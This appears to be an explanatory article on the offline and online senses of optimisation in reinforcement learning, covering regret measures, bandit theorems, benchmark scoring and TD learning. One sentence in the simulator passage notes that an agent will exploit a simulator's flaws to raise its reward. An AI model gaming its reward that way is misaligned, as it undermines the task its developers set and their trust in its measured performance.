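# Offline and online optimisation in reinforcement learning

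## What "offline" and "online" mean, and the basics of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program tries something, receives a number that rates the result, and shifts towards actions that scored higher. It learns from these ratings rather than from examples labelled with the correct answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning for board games, robots and recommendation systems, and more recently for the language models behind chat assistants.

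Reinforcement learning borrows the words "offline" and "online" from computer science and now uses them with at least four overlapping meanings. As a result, two people can agree on the facts about a system and still disagree on whether it learns online.

### One example: a program that suggests text

A program inside a text editor could propose the next few words. The writer would press a key to accept the proposal or keep typing to dismiss it. Programmers already have something like this. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) describes how the company Cursor trains the suggestion model in its code editor. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

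The *policy* is the rule that maps what the program observes to what it does. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as a function $\pi$ that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For the text suggester, the state is the document so far, and each action is either showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network whose weights $\theta$, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine its behaviour.

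The *reward* is the number that rates an action. Jain gives a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds one quarter. So a policy that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when it has better than a one-in-four chance of acceptance, although nobody wrote that threshold into the program. (Cursor's actual reward is more complicated; among other things it takes account of the length of the suggestion.)

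A *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy in its environment, with the rewards it earned. Here it could be a single writing session: the text at each moment, what the program showed, what the writer did, and the resulting numbers. Actions early in a rollout usually affect what happens later, since an accepted sentence becomes part of the text that the next suggestion has to continue. The quantity to maximise is therefore a total over the whole run. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

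$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the expectation averages over the rollouts that $\pi$ produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A *simulator* stands in for the environment, so that a policy can produce rollouts without acting in the real one. A simulator for the text suggester might replay old documents and count a suggestion as accepted whenever it matches what the writer typed next. In *Offline vs. Online Reinforcement Learning*, Simonini warns that simulators are hard and expensive to build, and that an agent will exploit their flaws if doing so increases its reward. The replay simulator is flawed because it counts a suggestion as a failure when the writer would have accepted it but did not think of it.

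*Stochastic gradient descent* is the standard procedure for adjusting the weights. It estimates from a small random sample of data which way to nudge each weight so as to reduce an error score, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning the error score can simply be the expected reward with its sign flipped, so going down the one means going up the other. For single-step decisions like Cursor's, the direction of improvement is

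$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)\; R(s,a)\right],$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $R$ the reward. In words: make each sampled suggestion more probable if it earned a positive reward and less probable if it earned a negative one, in proportion to the size of the reward.

The average in that formula is over actions sampled from the policy with its *current* weights, so after one update, the existing sample comes from an outdated policy. Cursor therefore releases the new version to users and collects new data, a cycle that Jain says takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

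### Four meanings of the same two words

In computer science, an offline algorithm has the whole input before it starts, while an online algorithm processes each piece as it arrives. To sort a hand of cards, for example, selection sort searches all the cards for the lowest, puts it first, and repeats this with the rest, so it can't begin until every card has been dealt. Insertion sort takes one card at a time and puts it in order among those already in the hand, so it can start while the dealer is still dealing.

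Operations researchers extend the idea to decisions made without knowing the future, and they call the field "online optimization". For example, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10, but doesn't know how long the snow will last. Renting for ten days and then buying never costs more than twice what the skier would have paid knowing the length of the season. Researchers in the field usually judge a strategy this way, by comparing it with the best choice someone could have made knowing the whole input in advance.

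A separate distinction concerns which outcomes count. Abram Demski drew it in *Selection vs Control*, a 2019 essay on the Alignment Forum. In *offline optimisation*, only the final output counts, so poor intermediate candidates do no harm beyond the computation they use. One example is simulated annealing, a search method that builds a candidate, scores it, and tries again with a variation. In *online optimisation*, each outcome counts as it happens, including the outcomes of actions taken while the system is still learning. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies only one path, and every correction changes which paths remain open.

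The multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, sits close to the border. Nothing the player does alters the machines, so the problem looks like a plain search for the best one. Demski still puts it on the online side, because the player keeps the result of every pull and so has to weigh trying an uncertain machine against going back to the best one so far. (What the player loses along the way, compared with always choosing the best machine, goes by the name of regret.)

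Demski notes that this use of "online optimization" differs slightly from the common one. The ski-rental problem is online in both senses, since the skier doesn't know the future and pays real money for each day's rent. Insertion sort is online only in the common sense. It takes its input piece by piece, but the partly sorted list doesn't matter, so it is offline as an optimiser. Demski does not treat the distinction between offline and online as final. He considers natural selection an obvious case of search, although it looks much more like an online process than an offline one.

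The text suggester could be trained before release or while writers are using it. A company might train it against the replay simulator for months and release it once it is good, so that writers never see the thousands of silly suggestions it makes in the early weeks. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant also predicts a programmer's next edit, works closer to this pattern. It uses reinforcement learning among other methods and ships the results as a series of model releases. At Cursor, programmers see the output of every version along the way, so they get worse suggestions when a version performs badly.

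Reinforcement learning researchers usually use "offline" in another sense. In "offline RL", the learner receives a fixed set of recorded experience and may not gather more. *Fixed-dataset RL* is a less ambiguous name for this. Levine and colleagues contrast it with two arrangements in which the learner keeps acting. In the simplest, each version of the policy learns only from data it has just collected. In the second, all versions add their experience to a shared store, the replay buffer, and the newest version learns from the whole store. In fixed-dataset RL, another policy, possibly an unknown one, has collected all the data beforehand, and the learner does not interact with the environment until training is over.

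Their medical example shows why anyone would accept such a restriction. The actions are tests and treatments, and the data are the histories of patients whose physicians made the choices. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient and would not allow a half-trained one to do so, so old records may be the only data available. But the learner can then never try an action that is missing from the records.

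A useful test for this sense is whether the model being trained affects the data it learns from. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) applies this test to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's comparisons of a language model's answers. In the offline version, a reference model writes all the answers before training, so training cannot change them. In the online version, the policy fitted to the first $t-1$ rounds of comparisons writes the answers in round $t$.

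Related terms add to the confusion. "Batch reinforcement learning" often means learning from a fixed dataset, but Levine and colleagues point out that "batch" can also describe a method that updates on one batch of data and then collects another. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) identifies "off-policy" as another frequent source of confusion. The term means only that the data came from a policy other than the one being learned, so a learner with a replay buffer is off-policy even while it collects new data.

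The fourth meaning, used in language-model training, is based on that last distinction. A language model is a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a complete answer is a rollout. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort training methods by whose answers the model learns from. On-policy learning uses answers sampled from the current model. Off-policy learning uses answers from elsewhere, such as human experts, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same one. They warn that this division is related to the offline/online division but not identical to it. In practice, many people in the field use the two pairs of terms interchangeably.

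Whether data are on-policy or off-policy can depend on when they are used. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), a rollout is on-policy in the round that produced it and off-policy in every later round. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes a system in which one process generates new answers while another learns from the previous ones. This system is online by the reinforcement learning definition because its data are always fresh, but it is off-policy because the weights have usually changed by the time an answer is used.

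*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference between offline and online training as a matter of degree. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, using a method that takes one correct and one incorrect answer to a problem and makes the correct one relatively more likely. A separate copy of the model wrote the answers, and the researchers varied the number of weight updates between refreshes of that copy. Training is offline if the copy is never refreshed, and fully online if it is refreshed after every update. On a test set of competition-style problems, the untrained model scored 47.4%. Offline training raised the score to 53.7%, refreshing every 100 updates to 58.9%, and refreshing after every update to 58.7%. Standard errors were between 1 and 2 points, so the last two scores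 are indistinguishable. At least for this model, training on fairly recent answers helped a good deal, but using answers from the exact current weights made no visible further difference.

Every setting of that dial is offline in Demski's sense, because no user depended on the practice answers. In the instruction-following part of the study, the researchers kept only the saved version of the model that scored best on held-out prompts. When Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one family of methods does without "online optimization", he means that it skips sampling and scoring new answers, a loop that is itself offline in Demski's sense.

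### Five cases

The senses about outcomes and data matter most for judging a learning system. The table shows how both apply to some familiar cases.

| Case | Which outcomes count? | Where do the data come from? |
|---|---|---|
| A Go program that trains by playing itself | **Offline**: only the finished program's matches count | **Online**: it plays new games throughout training |
| A treatment policy that learns from hospital logs | **Offline**: only the finished policy could reach a patient | **Offline**: the records exist before training starts |
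| An advertising system with hourly updates | **Online**: every advertisement earns or wastes money | **Online**: each hour brings responses to the system's own choices |
| A language model that learns from graded answers | **Offline**: no user relies on the practice answers | **Online** if the model writes new answers during training, **offline** if the graded answers are a stored set |
| A robot that learns on the factory floor | **Online**: every dropped part is a real loss | **Online**: it learns from its own attempts |

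Reinforcement learning researchers correctly call the Go program online, because it learns from games it has just played. As an optimiser, however, it is offline, because the games it loses to itself do no harm and only the finished network's play matters. This difference in usage can make correct statements seem contradictory. Levine and colleagues call reinforcement learning a "fundamentally online learning paradigm", while Demski remarks that people very often use it as an offline algorithm. Both are right, because Levine and colleagues are talking about how the data arrive and Demski is talking about which results count.

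No row could pair online outcomes with offline data, because a learner that has only a log takes no actions while it learns, so there are no outcomes to count. The robot's classification, however, could change. If the same arm learned in a fenced test cell with scrap parts, and the finished policy were then copied to the production line, it would be a case of offline optimisation (apart from the wear on the arm), with no change to its code. Whether optimisation is online in this sense therefore depends on how people use an algorithm, not only on the algorithm itself.

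Reinforcement learning was developed for agents that act and learn at the same time, and much of its machinery exists to serve such agents. Yet much of its use today is train-then-fix, in which engineers train a policy to completion, freeze its weights and release it. People use the method, in Demski's words, "to produce effective agents, rather than as an effective agent". If only the finished policy matters, it isn't obvious that the online machinery helps. Black-box search, which tries altered parameters and compares total scores without looking inside the rollouts, had beaten reinforcement learning on some problems, and Demski found this unsurprising. If the agent should keep learning after release, gradient descent is awkward because performance can drop sharply before it improves, and real users would experience the drop. Freezing the weights avoids this problem, but a frozen policy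 may become outdated as the world changes, and people disagree about whether it is safer to freeze a policy or let it keep learning.

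## Two ways to score the same learner

Demski arrived at the distinction between offline and online optimisation while trying to draw a different one, between selection and control. He wrote *Selection vs Control* in reply to a post about "mesa-optimizers", which are trained systems that do some optimising of their own. Under that post's definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it also represents internally. This excludes thermostats and plants, although plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. Demski wanted to include such cases, so he divided optimisation into two kinds.

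He called the two halves *selection*, with simulated annealing as the typical case, and *control*, with the heat-seeking missile. The difference matters when measuring how well a process optimises. For a search, it is enough to compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate. For the missile, the observer has to decide what would have happened otherwise, and there is no single correct baseline.

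Many systems contain both a controller and a search. A chess program is a controller during a game, since every move counts and none can be taken back, but it chooses each move by searching through thousands of continuations. Engineers also often use search to find a controller, for example when they train a robot's neural network in a physics simulator. A good search is itself partly a controller, because each evaluation uses processing power, which makes the choice of what to evaluate next matter in its own right.

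### Why the bandit counts as control

Demski tried several ways of distinguishing selection from control. The quality of feedback doesn't separate them, because stochastic gradient descent is a search that works from noisy estimates, and a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller. Control also doesn't require earlier choices to change later options. Demski counts playing a multi-armed bandit as control, even though the options stay the same, because every pull has a real payoff, whereas a bad result in a pure search is only information. This led him to the comparison with offline and online algorithms.

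Demski called this the best definition so far but thought it missed something. His counterexample was natural selection, a search that has no final output and in which every generation has to survive. He suspected that the real difference was closer to the one between a map and a territory, since a search usually runs inside a model while a controller acts on the world directly. He also considered a weaker view, that "selection" and "control" describe two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of thing, and said he was still somewhat confused.

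One commenter on the essay thought natural selection was a weak counterexample, for three reasons. Evolution can only modify organisms that already exist, the quality of an organism depends on earlier "choices" because its rivals and predators evolved too, and what matters is how well the current generation does. On this reading, natural selection is a poor example of selection despite its name, and the offline/online criterion classifies it correctly. Demski had already answered the first point by arguing that a local search just limits itself to a shorter list of candidates, but the dependence on earlier choices is harder to dismiss.

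Other commenters doubted that the distinction predicts much. One argued that a machine built as a controller can emulate one built as a searcher, so knowing how a machine is built tells us little about what it will do. A co-author of the mesa-optimizer post liked the idea of two kinds of analysis but defended the original focus on search. He argued, with low confidence, that a searcher given a very unfamiliar input will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working.

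These objections concern what happens inside an optimiser. They barely affect the narrower question of which results to count, because the answer depends on who bears the losses. Mathematicians have defined that question precisely, at least for bandits.

### Cumulative and simple regret

The standard setting has $K$ options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Arm $i$ pays an average reward $\mu_i$, which the learner doesn't know, and the best arm pays $\mu^*$. In each round $t$ the learner pulls some arm $I_t$ and sees the reward. After $n$ rounds it recommends one arm, $J_n$. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, define two scores for such a learner:

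$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{I_t}\right),\qquad r_n=\mu^*-\mu_{J_n}.$$

$R_n$ is the *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost over the pulls compared with always pulling the best arm. $r_n$ is the *simple regret*, the reward lost each time someone uses the recommended arm. The pulls $I_1,\dots,I_n$ don't appear in the formula for $r_n$ and affect it only through what the learner finds out from them, which is why researchers call the task of minimising simple regret "pure exploration".

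Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the two scores with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the patients in the trial need curing, so each wrong treatment is a loss and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company can test several formulas for a cream before it sells any of them, so it cares about the regret of the one it puts on the market.

Their interest in simple regret came from programs that play the board game Go, such as MoGo. These programs simulated possible continuations for a fixed amount of computing time and then played one move. They chose which continuations to simulate using bandit strategies designed for low cumulative regret, even though simulating a bad move takes the same computing time as simulating a good one. In Demski's terms, they used a strategy designed for a controller to run a search.

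Current applications divide in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo et al., 2026) describes an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in simulation and then raced as a fixed controller, so its early crashes harmed nobody. The paper contrasts this agent with phone-based health programmes that learn when to send a person a prompt. In these programmes, a run of badly chosen prompts may lead the person to remove the app, which ends both the treatment and the learning.

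Simple regret also differs from the chance of picking the wrong arm. If two arms succeed 60% and 59.9% of the time, a short test will pick the worse one almost half the time, but that mistake loses only one success per thousand uses. Much of the literature still studies the chance of error. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) describes identifying the best arm as the dominant setting and simple regret as the least understood measure of pure exploration.

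### Two designs and 10,000 users

A small example shows how far apart the two scores can be. A company has two designs for a sign-up page that 10,000 users will see. One design succeeds with 60% of users and the other with 50%, but the company doesn't know which is which. It shows each design to $m$ users, then shows everybody else the one with more successes, tossing a coin if they tie.

Every user who sees the worse design costs the company 0.1 successes on average. The test sends $m$ users to the worse design, which costs $0.1m$. If the test picks the wrong winner, the remaining $10{,}000-2m$ users see the worse design too. With $p_m$ for the chance of a wrong pick, the expected cumulative regret is

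$$\mathbb{E}R = 0.1\,m + 0.1\,(10{,}000-2m)\,p_m .$$

The difference between the two observed success rates has mean 0.1 and variance $(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)/m = 0.49/m$. The normal approximation gives $p_m\approx\Phi\left(-0.1/\sqrt{0.49/m}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $m=100$ the standard deviation is 0.07, so a wrong pick requires the difference to fall at least 1.43 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 7.7%. The expected loss is $10 + 980\times0.0766\approx 85$ successes.

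| Trials per design, $m$ | Chance of keeping the worse design | Expected successes lost among 10,000 users | Expected loss per use of the kept design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.6% | 160 | 0.0156 |
| 100 | 7.7% | 85 | 0.0077 |
| 275 | 0.9% | 36 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003% | 100 | 0.0000003 |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 500 | practically 0 |

The third column shows expected cumulative regret, which is lowest near $m=275$. A shorter test picks the wrong design too often, and a longer one sends too many people to a design that already looks worse. At $m=5{,}000$ the company tests on everybody, so it loses 500 successes and has no one left to show the better design to, even though its probability of misidentifying that design is below one in a billion billion.

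The fourth column shows expected simple regret, which always falls as the test gets longer. Suppose the 10,000 "users" are simulated and the winner goes to real customers afterwards. The 500 lost successes are then simulated too, so the longest available test is best. The designs, the data and the rule for picking a winner are the same in both cases, but the best test has 275 trials per option by the online standard and 5,000 by the offline standard.

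(In practice an offline search would stop well before 5,000, since going from 1,000 to 5,000 trials removes an error chance of three in a million and costs 8,000 more simulations. Once computing time has a price, the search has to economise on it, which is the controller-like element that Demski sees in every good search.)

Having more users brings the two standards closer only in a limited sense. A wrong choice does more harm when it affects more users, so the test that minimises cumulative regret gets longer. With a million users, it has about 685 trials per design, only two and a half times as many as with 10,000 users. The test therefore takes up a smaller share of the whole as the number of users grows.

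### The theorem on pure exploration

The company's rule is crude, because it fixes the length of the test in advance. A cleverer strategy would shift users towards the better-looking design as results come in. A well-known one is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". In each round it pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\ln t}{T_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the strategy has pulled it, and $\alpha>1$ sets how much to explore. The second term is large for arms with few pulls, so an arm gets another try if it either looks good or is still uncertain. The cumulative regret of UCB grows only in proportion to $\ln n$, and no strategy can achieve a slower rate of growth across all problems of this kind.

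It would be convenient if such a strategy also gave the best final recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, in the long run, it can't. Their theorem concerns arms that pay either 1 or 0. Suppose a strategy guarantees, for every set of such arms, an expected cumulative regret of at most $C\varepsilon(n)$, where $\varepsilon$ is some function of the number of rounds and the constant $C$ may depend on the arms. Now take any three or more arms whose success rates are all different and all below 1. Then there is a constant $D$, and an order in which to present these arms, such that

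$$\mathbb{E}r_n\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. This holds whatever rule the strategy uses to turn its results into a recommendation. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher the floor under the simple regret.

For UCB, $\varepsilon(n)$ is proportional to $\ln n$, and the floor becomes a power of $n$, of the form $n^{-c}$. Pulling all arms equally often does far better eventually. If the learner then recommends the arm with the best average, its expected simple regret is at most

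$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\Delta_i\,e^{-\Delta_i^2\lfloor n/K\rfloor},$$

with $\Delta_i=\mu^*-\mu_i$, and this shrinks exponentially in $n$.

The reason is that when an arm starts badly, a low-regret strategy has to give up on it after few pulls (on the order of $\ln n$) to keep its guarantee, because such an arm usually is bad. Occasionally, however, the best arm starts with a run of failures. If its success rate is $\mu$, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-\mu)^k$. When $k$ is around $c\ln n$, this probability is a negative power of $n$, so it falls only slowly as $n$ grows. If the worst arm has also produced only failures, the learner has no evidence to tell the two apart. Equal testing keeps pulling the unlucky arm, and the new results eventually correct the misleading early ones.

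The theorem has to allow the arms to be reordered, because otherwise a strategy with a built-in preference for, say, the first arm could be right by luck. The proof also needs a third arm, because the low-regret strategy needs something better to try when both the best and the worst arm have failed every time. So the theorem doesn't cover the company with two designs, although the direct calculation shows the same conflict there.

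A more important limitation is that the result applies to large $n$. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge this, and they simulated 20 arms to see what happens with fewer rounds. For moderate numbers of rounds, UCB chose a better final arm than equal testing did. With 200 pulls, for instance, equal testing gives each arm only ten, while UCB soon concentrates on the promising ones. Equal testing must eventually overtake UCB, but by then the simple regret is usually too small for the computer to represent. The theorem therefore shows that the two goals differ, but not that someone with a limited budget who cares only about the final choice should test everything equally.

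A strategy made for the purpose works better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes one called Successive Rejects, which works in $K-1$ phases, dropping the worst-looking arm after each and dividing its pulls among the rest. Its simple regret is of order $\exp\left(-c\,n/(H\ln K)\right)$, where $H=\sum_{i\neq i^*}1/\Delta_i^2$ measures the difficulty of the problem and $i^*$ is the best arm. The closer an arm is to the best one, the more it adds to $H$. Like UCB, Successive Rejects avoids wasting pulls on bad arms, but it keeps testing the serious contenders even when one of them is slightly ahead.

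### From a good run to a good final choice

A strategy that does well along the way can still guarantee a decent final choice. After $n$ rounds, pick one of the past rounds at random and recommend the arm from that round. This amounts to recommending arm $i$ with probability $T_i(n)/n$. The expected regret of the recommendation is the average regret over all rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}r_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}R_n}{n}.$$

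This is the bandit form of *online-to-batch conversion*. In the example with $m=275$, the expected loss was 36 successes over 10,000 users, so a design drawn at random from the whole history has an expected loss of 0.0036 per use. Keeping the winner of the test gives 0.0009, a quarter of that. But the random draw's guarantee applies to any strategy, with no further analysis. It gives a strategy with cumulative regret of order $\ln n$ an expected simple regret of order $(\ln n)/n$. By the theorem, no recommendation rule could make that simple regret fall exponentially.

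The conversion also works in the opposite direction. Bubeck and colleagues take any strategy whose simple regret goes to zero and alternate between exploring and using what it has found. The first round of exploration is followed by one round of use, the second by two, the third by three, and so on. Only about 140 of the first 10,000 rounds go to exploration, and the average loss per round goes to zero as the run continues. So any problem that a learner can solve by one standard, in the weak sense that the average loss eventually vanishes, it can also solve by the other, and the two standards conflict only over how fast the learner improves.

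For full reinforcement learning, where actions change the state, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, use the same pair of scores with policies in place of arms. If $V^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in one episode (a single run with a fixed number of steps) and $V^*$ is the best possible value, then

$$\text{gap}(\hat\pi)=V^*-V^{\hat\pi},\qquad \text{Regret}(N)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(V^*-V^{\pi_t}\right),$$

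where $\hat\pi$ is the policy the learner hands over and $\pi_t$ is the one it used in episode $t$. The regret is exactly the sum of the gaps of all the policies along the way. Handing over one of those $N$ policies at random therefore gives an expected gap of $\text{Regret}(N)/N$, as with the bandit.

Their algorithm illustrates the difference between the two goals. For each policy, it computes an estimate of the value and a margin of uncertainty. While learning, it follows the policy with the highest estimate *plus* margin, because an uncertain policy may turn out to be excellent and trying it will show whether it is. If it has to return a policy at the end, it chooses the one with the highest estimate *minus* margin, because an uncertain policy may turn out to be bad and there is no more learning to gain from trying it.

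The learner in this study also starts with a log of earlier experience, and which log is useful depends on the goal. The learner needs a log that covers what the best policy does if it is to end with a small gap. A log that covers the inferior policies helps keep regret low, because the learner would otherwise have to use real episodes to rule them out. A company choosing which historical data to collect would therefore first have to know how it was going to score the result.

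### What research papers report

Reinforcement learning papers usually show progress as a *learning curve*, which plots performance against experience. If the curve shows the reward the agent earned in each training episode, the area under it is the total reward during learning, and the area between it and the best achievable level is the cumulative regret. The height of the curve at its right-hand end roughly measures how good the finished agent is.

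*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that learns to find its way through a maze. At first it reaches the goal by luck, then it wanders for so long that its score is practically zero. By the end it needs only 15 to 17 steps and scores between 0.84 and 0.86. Its average over the whole run is 0.827, close to its final scores because the run was long compared with the low-scoring period at the start. In a much shorter run, the final score might have been nearly as good but the average far worse.

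A learning curve may instead show performance in separate tests. Many researchers pause training at intervals, run the current policy several times, and plot the average return. Patterson and colleagues call these "offline returns" and match them with pure exploration, because rewards earned between tests don't count towards the score. If an agent explores by taking a random action one time in ten, those actions lower its online returns. They don't lower its offline returns, provided that the researchers switch them off for the tests. The behaviour that scores best can therefore differ between two curves with identical axes.

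The choice of score matters when picking a method. In *CMPUT 655 RL 1*, a set of university course slides, Machado has students decide between the two before they choose their settings: "The area under the curve or just the final policy?"

Papers on Atari games show how researchers have chosen between the two scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a collection of these games as a test for learning agents. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more with learning switched off. Only those 500 counted, so this is a simple-regret score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that an agent could explore for its whole training period, play terribly throughout, and still get the top score.

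The DQN team, whose system made deep reinforcement learning famous on these games, went further by testing the policy regularly during training and reporting the best version. This is sensible for someone who only wants a good policy, since they can release the best version rather than the last. But it hides instability like that seen on the game Centipede, where an older method, Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed features, reached a high score early and then collapsed, while DQN's best score was much lower but held up better. Reporting the best score also slightly overstates every method's performance. If twenty saved versions were equally good and their test scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. A second, independent test of the chosen version removes this bias.

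Other researchers proposed the area under the learning curve, which counts all the losses along the way. This measure also misses the collapse, because Sarsa(λ) did so well before its fall that it still beats DQN on area. Steady improvement, early success followed by failure, and wild swings between success and failure can all produce the same area, but the difference would matter a great deal to a user who has to keep using the agent.

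*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends an intermediate measure, the average score over the last 100 training episodes with learning still switched on, reported after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames of play. An agent scores worse if it still has to take many bad actions to learn, or if its performance collapses late in training. Unlike cumulative regret, the measure doesn't count bad play early on. The recommendation follows from the view that agents should keep improving as they go, so a researcher who only wants a finished policy has no particular reason to accept it.

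All of these scores can leave out the runs used to tune the learning algorithm. Its user must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each weight update or the frequency of random actions. According to *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the standard way to choose them is to run the resulting policies in the environment and compare how they perform. The published curve then shows only the runs with the best setting.

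The two-design example shows how much that can hide. Suppose the company didn't know that 275 was a good test length and tried each of the five lengths in the table on a separate group of 10,000 real users. It would lose about 880 successes in total, and could then truthfully report a method that loses 36. If the five groups were simulated, the search would lose no real successes and use only computing time. An online score for an algorithm with carefully tuned settings is thus often the result of an offline search over those settings.

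The Atari researchers were aware of part of this problem, so for the original benchmark they tuned their settings on five games and used the others only for the final evaluation. Later work has been less strict, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* mentions cases in which researchers tuned the settings for each game separately. Such results show what an algorithm can do after someone has found the right settings for a game, but an agent in a new environment, where every loss counts from the first step, has to start without that tuning.

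In other branches of machine learning, the usual remedy is to hold back some data and test the finished model on it. Patterson and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to an agent that learns in use, because it has no separate training phase and its performance only becomes visible once it is in use. They suggest choosing settings on a group of similar environments and hoping that these work in the new one, but they know of nobody who has followed the full procedure. The owner of a single physical plant also has no similar plants to test settings on. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022) proposes choosing the settings from logged data instead. This requires predicting from old records how a policy will perform while it is still changing, which is harder than judging a fixed one. The prediction needn't be perfect, though, because a learner that starts with mediocre settings can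 still adapt once it is running.

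## The case for agents that never stop learning

Richard Sutton, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Barto, thinks it is normal for an agent to keep adapting while it runs and odd to freeze it. In a 2026 podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he objected even to the term "continual learning", saying that "all learning is continual" and that the term implies there is another kind.

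The textbook presents reinforcement learning as learning from interaction, and the field grew partly out of psychologists' studies of how animals learn by trial and error. An animal has no training phase before its life begins. A squirrel working out how to get into a bird feeder still has to eat and avoid cats in the meantime, so its mistakes can leave it worse off. Sutton points out that nobody shows an animal the correct muscle movements, so it has to learn from the consequences of the movements it makes. He takes inspiration from animals without requiring AI systems to copy them, but the agent he has in mind is in much the same position as the squirrel. In Demski's terms, it faces an online optimisation problem.

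### Learning before the journey ends

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the textbook calls the idea most central to reinforcement learning, suits an agent in this position well. It is a way to learn predictions, usually of a *value*, the total reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards. The textbook's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* uses the example of a commuter who predicts how long the drive home will take.

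She leaves the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees that it is raining, and expects the rest to take 35 minutes. Her estimate for the whole journey is now 40 minutes, so her first prediction looks 10 minutes too low. The TD rule corrects it immediately:

$$V(S_t)\leftarrow V(S_t)+\alpha\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t)\right].$$

$V(S_t)$ is the old prediction (30 minutes), $R_{t+1}$ is the time that has passed since (5 minutes), and $V(S_{t+1})$ is the new prediction of the time remaining (35 minutes). The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the prediction moves. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no discounting ($\gamma=1$), the commuter updates her predicted journey time from the office to $30+0.1\times(5+35-30)=31$ minutes while she is still in the car park.

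The alternative, a Monte Carlo method, compares each prediction with what actually happened, so she can't correct any of them until she is home. That day she gets stuck behind a slow truck and arrives after 43 minutes. The table shows both kinds of correction for the whole journey, with a step size of 0.1.

| Where she is | Predicted minutes left | TD error, known at the next point | Prediction after TD | Error known on arrival | Prediction after Monte Carlo |
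|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 30 | +10 | 31 | +13 | 31.3 |
| Reaching the car | 35 | −5 | 34.5 | +3 | 35.3 |
| Leaving the highway | 15 | +5 | 15.5 | +8 | 15.8 |
| Behind the truck | 10 | +3 | 10.3 | +3 | 10.3 |
| Entering her street | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The TD errors add up to 13, the same error she finds by waiting. But the two methods move the second row's prediction, which she made at the car, in opposite directions. TD lowers it because the highway was faster than she expected. Monte Carlo raises it because of a truck that she met much later and probably won't meet again.

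An agent can use the same error to judge its actions. If things look better than predicted one step after an action, the agent makes that action more likely. It can do this at every step, even in a task with no end, where a pure Monte Carlo learner would never make a correction.

TD learning is also useful offline. Suppose the commuter moves to a new office but joins the same highway. With TD she can use her well-tested predictions from the highway onwards, whereas with Monte Carlo she must learn from the outcome of each complete journey, including any chance delays. TD would give her the same advantage in a simulator. The update suits an agent that must learn as it goes, but engineers can also use it to train an agent for a month and then stop the learning.

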